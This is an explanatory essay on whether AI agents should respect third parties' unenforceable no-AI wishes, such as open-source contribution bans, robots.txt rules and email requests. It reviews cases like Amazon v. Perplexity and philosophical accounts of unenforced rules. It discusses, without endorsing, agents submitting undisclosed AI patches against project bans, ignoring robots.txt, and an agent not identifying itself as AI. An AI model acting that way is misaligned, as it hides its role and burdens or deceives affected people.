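# Whether AI agents should honor third parties' unenforceable wishes about their use

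## What are no-AI notices, opt-out signals and informal norms?

Many people and organisations do not want AI used on their work, websites or messages, and they increasingly say so. Software maintainers may refuse AI-written code. A website owner may ask automated visitors to stay away, and the sender of an email may ask the recipient not to paste it into a chatbot. Often the person making the request can neither enforce it in court nor block the AI. Should an AI system working for somebody else respect the request anyway?

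An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as opening web pages or submitting code, to carry out a task for someone. Its *principals* are the people and organisations whose instructions it should follow, usually its user, the business that deploys it and the company that made it. A *third party* is anyone else whom the agent's work affects. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a bug in a program that volunteers maintain. The developer is a principal, and the volunteers are third parties because they didn't give the agent the task but will have to read whatever it sends them. An *unenforceable wish* is a preference that someone expresses but cannot enforce through law or technical barriers. The law backs some wishes about AI, but their wording alone rarely shows which ones.

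### Notices

A *no-AI notice* is a statement in ordinary language that its author does not want AI in some place or for some purpose. The clearest examples come from open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. Outsiders propose a change by opening a "pull request" (PR), and the project's maintainers, often volunteers, review it and accept or refuse it. Many projects keep a file of contribution rules, where maintainers put their notices. Open Source Says No, an online catalogue, collects the wording of these policies. The maintainers of Servo, a web engine, write that contributions "must not include content generated by large language models". The maintainers of immich, a photo manager, are gentler: "We ask you not to open PRs generated with an LLM." The rules for stb, a set of C libraries, are stricter than both and exclude even bug reports that an AI has reviewed or analysed.

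Maintainers have some power to enforce a no-AI rule because they can close pull requests, but they have trouble recognising AI-written ones. The developers of QEMU, an emulator, decline contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content", but they can rarely confirm that belief. A contributor who submits a competent AI-written patch without disclosing it will probably get it accepted, so the rule works only if the contributor or the contributor's agent cooperates.

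Forums have similar rules. On 24 October 2026, the moderators of the Reddit community r/opensource banned AI projects. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the new rules also shut out solo maintainers and people who do not speak English. *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) added that the rules exclude posts translated by AI, and that a promise to revisit the rules followed within days.

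Most notices are written for people, but a few are written for AI agents. Some projects now keep a file named AGENTS.md, which coding agents read for instructions about the project. The maintainers of JabRef, a reference manager, use theirs to tell agents not to write entire pull requests or automate their submission. The website Agent's Please? offers a shorter notice, a badge that shows whether a project wants AI use.

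### Signals and robots.txt

An *opt-out signal* is a machine-readable statement that automated visits or uses are unwelcome. The usual one is *robots.txt*, a text file in which a site's owner tells automated visitors which pages not to request. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found the file on 55.6% of the million most visited websites, and a rival "noai" page tag on fewer than 0.2%. A complete robots.txt can be four lines long:

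```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot is a *crawler*, a program that automatically collects many web pages for a search index or for training AI. OpenAI uses it to gather training text. A crawler that follows the convention downloads robots.txt and looks for a group of rules under its own name. GPTBot has a group here, and the single slash in it matches every address on the site, so GPTBot should request nothing more. All other crawlers should follow the group marked with an asterisk and skip only addresses that begin with /drafts/. A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group. If two rules within a group conflict, the longer one applies, or "Allow" if they are the same length. An address that no rule matches is open, so under the convention an owner who writes no rules has not refused any crawler.

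In 1993 and 1994 some crawlers, then known as robots, swamped servers with rapid requests or triggered scripts with side effects, such as voting forms. Martijn Koster proposed the convention in 1993 as a remedy. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) records that most robot authors on a mailing list had agreed to it by 30 June 1994, and describes it as "not enforced by anybody". Three days later, in *ANNOUNCE*, Koster (1994) told a wider audience that most robots in operation already used the method or had promised to.

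In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, issued the convention as a formal standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (RFC 9309; Koster, 2022). The standard settled how to match rules, handle errors and store copies of the file, but it kept compliance voluntary. It describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". Owners who need to block access should use a real barrier, such as a password. Listing a private folder in robots.txt also reveals its location.

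Besides crawling, AI systems make *user-triggered fetches*, which are page requests prompted by something a user has just asked. Google defines a crawler as a program that discovers and scans websites automatically, and a fetcher as one that typically makes a single request on behalf of a user. OpenAI gives its fetcher a separate name, ChatGPT-User, and the four-line file above would let it read everything outside /drafts/. Many owners who block GPTBot may not realise this. Even naming the fetcher in robots.txt may not keep it out. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to visits that a user initiates, and Google says its own user-triggered fetchers generally ignore them.

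### Informal norms

An *informal norm* is an unwritten, shared expectation about conduct that people uphold by habit and disapproval rather than by law. For example, someone who writes a personal letter about a death in the family expects the recipient to write the reply. A machine-written reply would offend many such writers if they found out, as a secretary's form letter would have. People don't usually add a no-AI notice to such a letter, so an agent drafting the reply must infer the expectation from the situation.

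People write norms like this down once others start to break them. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Voice* (2026), a template that any software project can adopt, welcomes code written with AI but includes the rule "Never let an LLM speak for you". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Maintainers who adopt it want contributors to use their own words, even if the grammar is bad.

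### Reading, contributing and training

People who object to AI may not want an AI to read something, may not want it to send or contribute something to them, or may not want a company to train a model on their work. The stb rules cover reading and contributing, while *Human Voice* restricts only some of what contributors send. Website owners can refuse training but still permit search because each kind of crawler has its own name. A draft standard of October 2026, described in specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, would give all companies one shared name for refusing training.

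The distinctions blur a little. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a chatbot company trains on its users' conversations, text from a site that refused GPTBot can still end up in the training data through a user-triggered fetch. But the company decides what goes into training, and an agent in the middle of a task has little influence over that. The agent does encounter pages it could open and forms it could submit, so what follows is mainly about reading and contributing.

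### How common the wishes are

Outright bans on AI-generated contributions to open-source software are few but prominent. Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with such bans on 11 November 2026. One of them, immich, has nearly 119,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. Some of the others are not hostile to AI. The makers of Meilisearch, an AI-powered search engine, refuse AI-generated content from outside contributors. So do the maintainers of a popular list of add-ons for Anthropic's model Claude, who cite an "influx of PRs" (pull requests, or proposed changes).

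Open-source projects that have rules on AI contributions more often set conditions than ban them. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, screened the 800 most-starred repositories on GitHub, excluding those that were not software, and found 37 with explicit rules on AI contributions. Links from those led to 30 more. Of the 67 projects, 14 leaned towards prohibition, 40 admitted AI work on conditions, such as disclosure and a human who answers for the code, and 13 applied their ordinary quality standards regardless of the tool. These figures do not show how common such policies are, because the researchers sought out projects with rules, and they call explicit rules rare in open source. The analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 86 organisations for *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* and found a similar balance. Most organisations with a formal policy permit AI-assisted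 contributions, and complete bans cluster among low-level system projects, where reviewers' time is scarcest.

A policy that permits some AI use can still exclude an agent. Yang and colleagues found that 43% of the projects that allow AI conditionally prohibit some kinds of AI input, such as fully AI-generated pull requests. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, accept AI "solely in an assistive capacity" and require contributors to disclose it. An agent that wrote and submitted a patch on its own without disclosing its role would violate both conditions.

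On the web, refusals vary with the kind of site. Among the million most visited sites in September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot and 6.5% blocked ChatGPT-User. For comparison, 4.0% blocked Google's ordinary search crawler. The share refusing GPTBot rose to about a quarter among the top thousand sites, and to 34.2% among news outlets. Young companies that want to be found behave quite differently. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the files of 569 startups in October 2026: 18 blocked a training crawler and only 5 blocked a user-triggered fetcher. (They run a company that sells measurements of how visible a site is in AI answers.)

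A line in robots.txt may not reflect anyone's considered wish. Mehri and colleagues note that a crawler's name in the file shows only that a person "or some template" put it there. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample, 64.1% of the files contained only rules for all crawlers, and some of those owners may never have thought about AI. A written contribution policy in which maintainers give their reasons is much better evidence of what they want.

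### The reasons people give

Maintainers complain most consistently about the work of reviewing. AI has made code easy to produce, but checking it takes as much work as before. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a command-line tool, write, "Review is the bottleneck." Those of FastAPI, a web framework, liken careless AI submissions to a denial-of-service attack on human effort. Yang and colleagues describe how a member of the steering committee for Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, submitted 19,000 lines of code generated with Anthropic's Claude Code. More than 80 developers signed a petition for a project-wide ban.

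A second worry is about licences. QEMU's developers consider the copyright status of AI output "ill-defined", and the NetBSD operating system's rules treat such code as "presumed to be tainted". This worry applies however good the patch is, so a user who tests a fix carefully before sending it partly addresses Oh My Zsh's complaint but not NetBSD's.

Other objections are to AI itself, or to the companies that sell it. In *Avoiding generative AI development tools* (2025), Creative Commons' technology team objects on cost-benefit grounds. It considers the tools overhyped and inefficient, and will accept no AI-generated code or content until further notice. Members of Codeberg, an association that hosts open-source projects, voted 358 to 144 in July 2026 to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, which people build largely by prompting an AI. They also adopted a statement that AI tools such as language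 models are incompatible with responsible open-source work. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) adds that the technology burdens people who never subscribed to it.

Website owners' objections tend to be about money and credit. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say the resistance arose because companies used people's work without payment or attribution. Several newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals but refuse others, so their objection is to the terms. A site that depends on advertising also has reason to object to a user-triggered fetch, since a reader who has the summary may never open the page.

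### Three cases

In case A, a software project bans AI contributions, and a user who may not know this asks an agent to fix a bug and submit the fix. Partway through, the agent finds the ban in the contribution rules. It could fix the user's own copy without sending the maintainers anything, but submitting the fix would give them an AI contribution they said they did not want, and they might never find out that an AI wrote it.

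In Case B, a user asks the assistant to summarise one article on a site whose robots.txt disallows the assistant's fetcher by name. The user could open the article in a browser without anyone objecting. The file doesn't show whether the owner cares a great deal about lost readers or pasted in a list of names from a template.

In case C, a colleague's email contains the sentence "please don't run this through AI", and the recipient asks an agent for a summary. This is a personal request from someone the user knows, who gives no reason for it. The contents may be confidential, or the colleague may simply want a human to read them. The agent has already begun reading the email when it reaches the request, so it can't respect the wish fully and can only decide whether to go on and write the summary.

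## Which of these wishes does the law back?

A wish about AI can be unenforceable for three reasons. The law may not cover it. A rule may exist that nobody can enforce in practice, because breaches are hard to detect or a lawsuit would cost far more than the harm. Or the law may be unsettled, so neither side knows who would win.

No rule covers the colleague's email in case C. A sentence in an email doesn't bind the person who receives it. If the recipient had signed a confidentiality agreement, or if their employer prohibited staff from putting messages into outside software, their legal duty would come from that agreement or policy, not from the email.

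In case A, the maintainers who banned AI contributions mostly have no legal remedy. Some projects ask contributors to certify where their code came from, and someone who falsely certified that no AI had helped might be liable for the misstatement. The maintainers would still have to prove that AI wrote the patch and then show a loss, which might be only an hour of a volunteer's time. Contributors who certify nothing probably break no legal rule by using AI.

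Case B, in which robots.txt disallows the assistant's fetcher, is unsettled in the United States. Although the convention dates from 1994, few judges have considered it. Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law, searched a database of US cases for the term and its variants and found 17 results. "We still don't know if they are legally effective instructions," Goldman writes in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*

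### Is robots.txt a lock?

Ziff Davis v. OpenAI prompted Goldman's search. Ziff Davis, a publisher of technology and entertainment websites, alleged that it had used robots.txt files to tell GPTBot to stay away and that OpenAI collected its pages anyway to train ChatGPT. One claim relied on section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress wrote that section for digital locks, such as the encryption on a film disc.

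In *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim on 15 December 2025. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a visitor must apply some information, process or treatment to get in, such as a password. A crawler needs none of these to get past robots.txt, because it can ignore the file and request the page. Stein compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", and held that disregarding such a request is not circumvention. On 18 December, he refused to let Ziff Davis add allegations about OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt, the industry's practice and OpenAI's changes to GPTBot.

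The decision interprets only one section of one statute, and several of Ziff Davis's other claims survived. Goldman points out that it leaves open whether ignoring robots.txt could be trespass to chattels, an old tort of interfering with movable property that US courts have extended to servers. It also leaves open whether ignoring robots.txt could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The Supreme Court has suggested that access under the CFAA depends on whether technological "gates" are up or down, and robots.txt doesn't look much like a gate because it doesn't block access. Goldman says a scraper should cite Stein's opinion as a reason to treat robots.txt as legally irrelevant.

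An earlier dispute supports the same conclusion. hiQ Labs collected data from LinkedIn against the company's wishes, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the CFAA did not apply. But according to *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (Chang and He, 2025), the judges suggested that companies in LinkedIn's position could instead sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement or trespass to chattels.

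Robots.txt has some indirect force in copyright cases. Chang and He discuss Field v. Google (2006), in which an author sued over Google's stored copies of web pages. The author knew how to tell Google not to keep copies but had not done so, and the court treated that silence as an implied licence. By the same logic, an owner who writes an exclusion can rebut the defence of implied licence. The owner must still show that the copying infringed copyright, and the company may have other defences, such as fair use.

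### When do a website's terms bind a visitor?

Owners can also refuse AI in their terms of use and sue for breach of contract. Terms generally bind a visitor who has notice of them and agrees to them. Clicking "I agree" usually establishes both. If the terms are linked at the foot of the page, US courts ask whether the visitor knew of them or a reasonable visitor would have noticed them, and whether the visitor then did something that counts as agreement.

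Agreement can be implied. In Register.com v. Verio (2004), Verio's software had repeatedly collected contact details from Register.com's database, and Verio knew the conditions attached to each result. The court held that taking a benefit while knowing its conditions counts as accepting them.

*Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI crawlers. A human visitor can plausibly say that they never opened the terms, but a crawler that copies a whole site copies the terms too. The paper argues that the crawler's operator therefore has actual notice of any terms that prohibit scraping or AI training, so those terms are enforceable and the website can sue for breach. Atkinson would exempt nonprofits that mainly do scientific research.

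One weakness is that a company can have a copy of the terms without knowing what they say, since its crawler may store them among billions of pages that nobody at the company opens. Atkinson's side can answer with a Canadian case that Chang and He cite, Century 21 v. Rogers Communications (2011), in which the court held that a company cannot escape liability merely by automating its visits. That reply is persuasive against a company that knows publishers commonly prohibit scraping, but weaker if the company's crawler happened to pick up an unusual clause.

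The main objection concerns the effect on everyone else. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Goldman warns that if websites put up more contractual barriers, people could accidentally incur serious liability unless they checked their permission to visit every site. AI agents make this worse, because an agent that opens forty pages to plan a holiday might commit its user to forty contracts the user hasn't seen. Atkinson's argument is also easier to apply to an agent than to a crawler, since an agent that opens the terms during a task can interpret them and tell its user. In case B, though, the agent opens only the article and may never come across the terms.

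Federal copyright law is a further obstacle because it overrides state-law claims that protect equivalent rights. For that reason, the court also dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI, as Loeb & Loeb explain in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). A contract claim that amounts to a complaint about copying could fail in the same way, although the owner could reply that a contract, unlike copyright, involves a promise.

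### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on AI agents concerns an agent that had a user's permission to use a website but not the site owner's. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet. Its built-in agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon from inside the user's password-protected account. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter sent on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) told Perplexity to stop using Comet's agents to "covertly intrude" into the store. Amazon sued soon afterwards. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant broke its terms and did not identify itself as an AI, and that this violated the CFAA and a similar California statute.

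On 9 March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case went on. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that the browser entered "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a customer cannot authorize an agent on the shop's behalf. The Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), and cancelled it on 4 August.

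The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's machine. Its Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

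The judges also worried, as McCarthy notes, that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They limited their decision to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them and did not rule on whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

The reasoning may not apply to case B. Many assistants fetch pages from their maker's servers, so a court could more easily find that the company itself accessed the website. But the article in case B is open to anyone, while Amazon's accounts require passwords. After hiQ, a website owner would struggle to bring a hacking claim over a public page.

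Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the unintended consequences of letting agents in (summarised in MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court that relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The district court has not yet ruled on the contract theory.

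Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin quotes the message Muse's users now see, which says that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon has a much stronger legal basis for this than it would from a notice on a public page, because shoppers have accounts and have accepted the terms. The customer may therefore be the one in breach. An agent that ignores such terms could expose its user to a claim or a closed account, so it has a reason to stop even if it cares only about the user.

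### Two signals with legal force

In the European Union, a machine-readable refusal can change what a company may lawfully copy. Article 4 of Directive 2019/790, on copyright, lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4(3) removes that permission if the copyright holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material online. A company that then copies the work for mining without a licence or another exception infringes copyright. The copyright holder doesn't have to prove that anyone agreed to a contract or bypassed a technical barrier.

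An owner's reservation doesn't stop research organisations and cultural heritage institutions from mining works for scientific research under Article 3. The Directive also doesn't name robots.txt or any other format for the reservation, and German courts have differed over whether an ordinary sentence in a site's terms is machine-readable. The rule fits the mass collection of training data best. An assistant that summarises one article for one reader may not be "mining" it, so even a European owner might not be able to use Article 4(3) in case B.

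People use Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser signal, to tell websites not to sell or share their personal information. A browser with GPC switched on adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to each page request. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) explains that Californian law gives consumers the right to opt out in this way and requires every browser to include the feature from 2027. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement actions over GPC, and compliance is slowly improving. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, depended on self-regulation and failed.

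GPC is technically no stronger than robots.txt, since the recipient can ignore either. It works better because Californian law gave people a right to refuse the sale of their data and then recognised GPC as a way to exercise that right. Public officials can also sue, so an individual with a tiny loss doesn't have to. Website owners who refuse user-triggered fetches have no comparable right, and neither do the maintainers in case A.

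### Should robots.txt become law?

Chang and He argue that robots.txt can create legal duties without a new statute. In their account, a site owner who publishes the file makes an offer, and a company accepts it by sending a robot to read the file and then the site. A contract also requires each side to give something of value. The owner gives content, and the robot may bring the site visibility, as a search engine does.

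The contract argument works poorly when a site refuses robots entirely. The rule in Register.com applies to someone who takes a benefit offered on conditions, but a robots.txt file that disallows the whole site offers the robot nothing to accept. The 2022 robots.txt standard also describes its rules as requests, so it is hard to show that owners and crawler operators meant to bind themselves. And an AI summary may reduce visits to the owner's site instead of increasing them.

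Chang and He also propose using negligence law, under which crawler operators would owe website owners a duty of care. They think trespass to chattels deals badly with intangible harms, and that a duty of care would deter harmful scraping and give owners a remedy. Negligence doesn't require the fiction that a crawler agreed to a contract, though courts would have to decide which losses count. For example, a site whose server crashes from too many requests has a much clearer complaint than one that loses a single page view.

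Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive, opposes giving robots.txt any legal force. In a message to an internet standards mailing list, which Muffett quotes in *[ai-control] prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, he called it "such a bad idea" and urged engineers not to add AI features to the standard. The quoted message gives no detailed reasons, but one may be that the Archive preserves copies of web pages, including pages that their owners later change or delete. A binding robots.txt would let owners keep those pages out of the historical record. Legal force would also make refusals binding even when owners had pasted them from a template without considering them.

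The case for making refusals legally binding is strongest for large-scale crawling. A company that collects millions of pages has the resources to check for refusals and keep records, and its crawling can impose real costs on a site. A binding rule against single visits would go much further, giving owners a legal say over which software people may use to read a public page. In the comments published with McCarthy's article, Goldman asks why the law shouldn't support a preference that Amazon had expressed so clearly, but adds that server operators tend to overclaim any legal power they have. A law modelled on the EU reservation, limited to particular uses and with exceptions for research, would give them less room to overclaim.

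### What is left

Many of the wishes an agent encounters in everyday work have no contract, copyright reservation or privacy statute behind them. These include most notices in open-source projects, most robots.txt rules as they apply to a single visit to a public page, and nearly all personal requests and informal norms.

Legal backing is a poor measure of how much a wish matters to the person who holds it. Maintainers who lose their evenings to machine-written patches may be worse off than a publisher whose article became one of billions in a training set, yet in Europe only the publisher has a statute to rely on. Legislators wrote rules for copying and for the sale of personal data, which were already legal subjects, but not for wasting a volunteer's time. Some people think an agent owes third parties only obedience to the law, and on that view it has no duty to honor the remaining wishes.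 Anyone who thinks those wishes deserve some weight needs reasons from outside the law.

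## Why do people follow rules that nobody enforces?

People follow many rules that no court or police officer enforces. They queue for buses, lower their voices in libraries and keep their friends' secrets. Legal philosophers have argued about such conduct for more than a century, mainly to learn what the law adds to it. They have found several reasons to follow an unenforced rule, some of which apply to no-AI notices much better than others.

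### Holmes's bad man and Hart's reply

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), told lawyers to look at the law as a "bad man" would, one who cares nothing for his neighbours' ethical rules but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. To such a man, a legal duty is only a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does a certain thing. A duty to keep a contract means that he must pay damages if he breaks it, "and nothing else".

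Holmes's bad man would ignore any wish that its author can't enforce. In case A, where an agent finds that a project bans AI contributions, he would ask what the maintainers could do if they caught him. They could close the pull request or perhaps block his account, so he would let the agent submit the patch. Holmes asked his audience to imagine themselves indifferent to morality only so that they could see clearly where the law stops. His argument leaves open whether an unenforceable wish creates a non-legal duty.

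H.L.A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, thought that predictive theories like Holmes's failed even as accounts of law. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagines a gunman who demands somebody's money. The victim is obliged to hand it over, but nobody would say that he has an obligation to. Conversely, a man who has bribed the police still has an obligation to report for military service, though he can safely stay at home. There is no contradiction in saying so, which means "obligation" can't mean only that punishment is likely.

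Hart thought these theories left out the *internal point of view*, the attitude of people who accept a rule and use it to guide themselves and judge others. Someone who watches a busy street long enough can predict that cars will stop at a red light, but drivers treat the light as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising anyone who doesn't. In an earlier chapter, *Sovereign and Subject*, Hart uses this attitude to distinguish rules from habits. Nobody reproaches a person for staying at home when the rest of the group goes to the cinema, as it usually does on Saturday night. But if the group has a rule that men bare their heads in church, people do reproach a man who keeps his hat on, and he will usually admit that they have a point.

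Accepting a rule in this sense doesn't require thinking it morally right. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), describes acceptance as a commitment to follow the rule, to criticise people who break it and to let others do the same. People can make that commitment out of self-interest (a judge may do it for the salary), respect for tradition or a wish to fit in.

Hart's account covers rules without legal force, since his examples include taking off one's hat in church and the rules of chess. But it describes what happens inside a group that already accepts a rule. If the regular contributors to a software project criticise one another for submitting AI-written patches, they have a rule against it. A stranger who submits a bug fix has never accepted that rule, and Hart doesn't explain why the stranger should. In case C, a colleague asks the recipient of an email not to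 run it through AI, and that request may not reflect any group's rule.

Hart also separates obligations from etiquette. People speak of an obligation when they press hard for conformity, consider the rule important to their life together, and recognise that it may conflict with what someone wants to do. Bans on AI contributions have begun to look like obligations in some places. The petition for a ban at Node.js, for example, was serious pressure. An ordinary request to keep AI away from an email is still closer to etiquette, though that etiquette is changing quickly.

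### Raz on authority

Perhaps a notice deserves obedience because of who wrote it. Joseph Raz spent much of his career asking when people should let someone else decide what they should do. In the abstract of *The Problem of Authority*, he describes this as the problem of justifying "subjecting one's will to that of another".

Raz's answer starts with two levels of reasons. A first-order reason counts for or against doing something, as rain counts for taking an umbrella. A second-order reason is about which first-order reasons to act on. An *exclusionary reason* is a second-order reason not to act on certain other reasons, even good ones. Raz thought legal norms give people both a first-order reason to do as the norm says and an exclusionary reason not to act on the considerations against it (Moreso 2024, *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons*).

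Suppose a mountain guide tells a hiker not to cross a certain slope today. The hiker has reasons to cross, such as the view and a shorter walk home, and a reason not to, the risk of an avalanche. The guide has already weighed these reasons. If the hiker treats the instruction as one more reason and weighs everything again, the risk counts twice and the guide's judgement is largely wasted. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do* quotes Raz as saying that a decision like the guide's is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends".

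Raz's *normal justification thesis* is the usual test of whose instructions deserve this treatment. Someone is subject to another person's legitimate authority if they would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following that person's directives than by relying on their own judgement. The guide passes because the hiker already has reason to stay alive and the guide knows more about snow. The guide's authority doesn't extend to the hiker's choice of career, where that knowledge doesn't help. Raz called this the service conception because, in his view, an authority serves the people it directs.

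Raz holds that exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons, are everywhere outside the law, so they don't depend on a court. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) examines how they might distinguish moral duties from ordinary reasons. Whoever writes a no-AI notice, however, will often fail Raz's normal justification thesis. Under that thesis, an authority is normally legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves.

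In case B, a site's robots.txt disallows the assistant's fetcher. The owner may reasonably want advertising income or a licensing fee, but hasn't considered whether the assistant's user has reason to read the article, and has no special knowledge about that. Obeying the file therefore wouldn't make the assistant any better at doing what it already had reason to do. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) raises a further difficulty. It examines Raz's condition that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. A visitor who can't tell a considered refusal from a pasted template would struggle to form such beliefs.

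In case A the maintainers have a better claim. They know how many patches are waiting, how much work earlier AI submissions caused, and what would happen if a licence problem surfaced. An agent that has just written a patch knows whether its tests pass, but it can't see the other submissions. If every agent with a decent patch made an exception for itself, the maintainers would have the same problem they had before the ban. When the question is what the project can handle, the agent would probably do better by following the ban than by trusting its own estimate.

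The maintainers' authority doesn't extend to the user's private copy of the program. They also aren't experts on whether AI companies are bad for society, which is the real objection behind some bans. The colleague in case C may have some narrow authority too, because the sender of an email often knows that a paragraph came from a client in confidence, and the recipient has no way to tell.

Raz's argument also assumes that the agent has some reason to care about the maintainers' time. The thesis concerns reasons that already apply to the agent, so the maintainers' better knowledge of the burden is irrelevant if the agent has no reason to avoid imposing it. Someone who thinks an agent should consider only its user's interests can accept the thesis and still tell the agent to submit the patch, unless the patch would also harm the user.

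Other philosophers doubt that knowledge can establish authority at all. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that the normal justification thesis offers "reasons of the wrong kind". Someone might manage your savings better than you do but have no right to demand that you follow their instructions. Applied to case A, the objection is that the maintainers' experience makes their ban excellent advice but doesn't explain why a contributor would wrong them by ignoring it. That seems right. If contributors do owe them compliance, it is more likely because the maintainers run the project.

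*The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* makes a more technical objection, arguing that exclusionary reasons are never necessary in deliberation. An agent could reach much the same result by treating the ban as strong evidence that an AI patch would be unwelcome and burdensome. The two approaches differ when the agent is very confident in its own work. If the ban is only evidence, enough confidence can outweigh it, whereas on Raz's view the ban excludes the agent's opinion of this particular patch. Since a careless agent may be as confident as a careful one, maintainers have good reason to prefer Raz's version.

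### Fair play

*Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* (Tosi, 2018) begins with a town where train passengers should buy a ticket from a machine, but nobody checks. Most people think it is wrong to board without paying, even if the train has empty seats and would run anyway. The *principle of fair play* is meant to explain why. Other passengers make the service possible by following a rule, and the free rider benefits without following it.

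Hart was the first to state the principle concisely, in 1955. He argued that people who restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. In 1964, the American philosopher John Rawls added that the scheme must be just and that a person must have *accepted* its benefits. In Tosi's version, the duty arises when the scheme is reasonably just, its benefits are real, the person has accepted them voluntarily, and cooperation requires some sacrifice from the participants. The person must then follow the scheme's own rules. Tosi compares these rules to the terms of a contract and rejects the idea that a beneficiary can choose some other way to reciprocate.

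Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, tried to refute the principle in 1974 with a story about a public address system. Your 364 neighbours decide to broadcast music, news and jokes to the whole neighbourhood, and they put each resident in charge for one day a year. You sometimes open a window and enjoy it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought you obviously don't have to take it, since you may prefer having no broadcasts to giving up a day for them. Otherwise people could create obligations simply by giving others benefits they hadn't asked for.

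Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, agrees about the story but thinks it doesn't count against Hart and Rawls, because the listener has received a benefit without accepting it. To accept a benefit, Simmons argues, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. In his example, a man named Jones angrily refuses to support a neighbourhood well. The others dig it anyway, and Jones sneaks out each night to take water that nobody will miss. Jones never consented, but he went out of his way to get the water, so he owes his share of the work.

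Simmons then asks how easily a person can avoid the benefit. It is hard to avoid a broadcast that fills the street or the protection of an army, so receiving them is little evidence that a person has accepted them. Taking a benefit that you have to fetch, like the water, is better evidence. Most of what a state provides arrives whether people want it or not, so Simmons doubted that fair play could explain why citizens should obey the state.

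Open-source software is more like the well, because users who download it have accepted the benefit. On Tosi's account, they then owe compliance with the rules of the scheme, and open-source licences typically let anyone run the code without contributing anything. An agent that builds its user's website from a free library therefore takes no unfair advantage, even if the library's maintainers refuse AI-written patches, because that rule covers only people who send patches.

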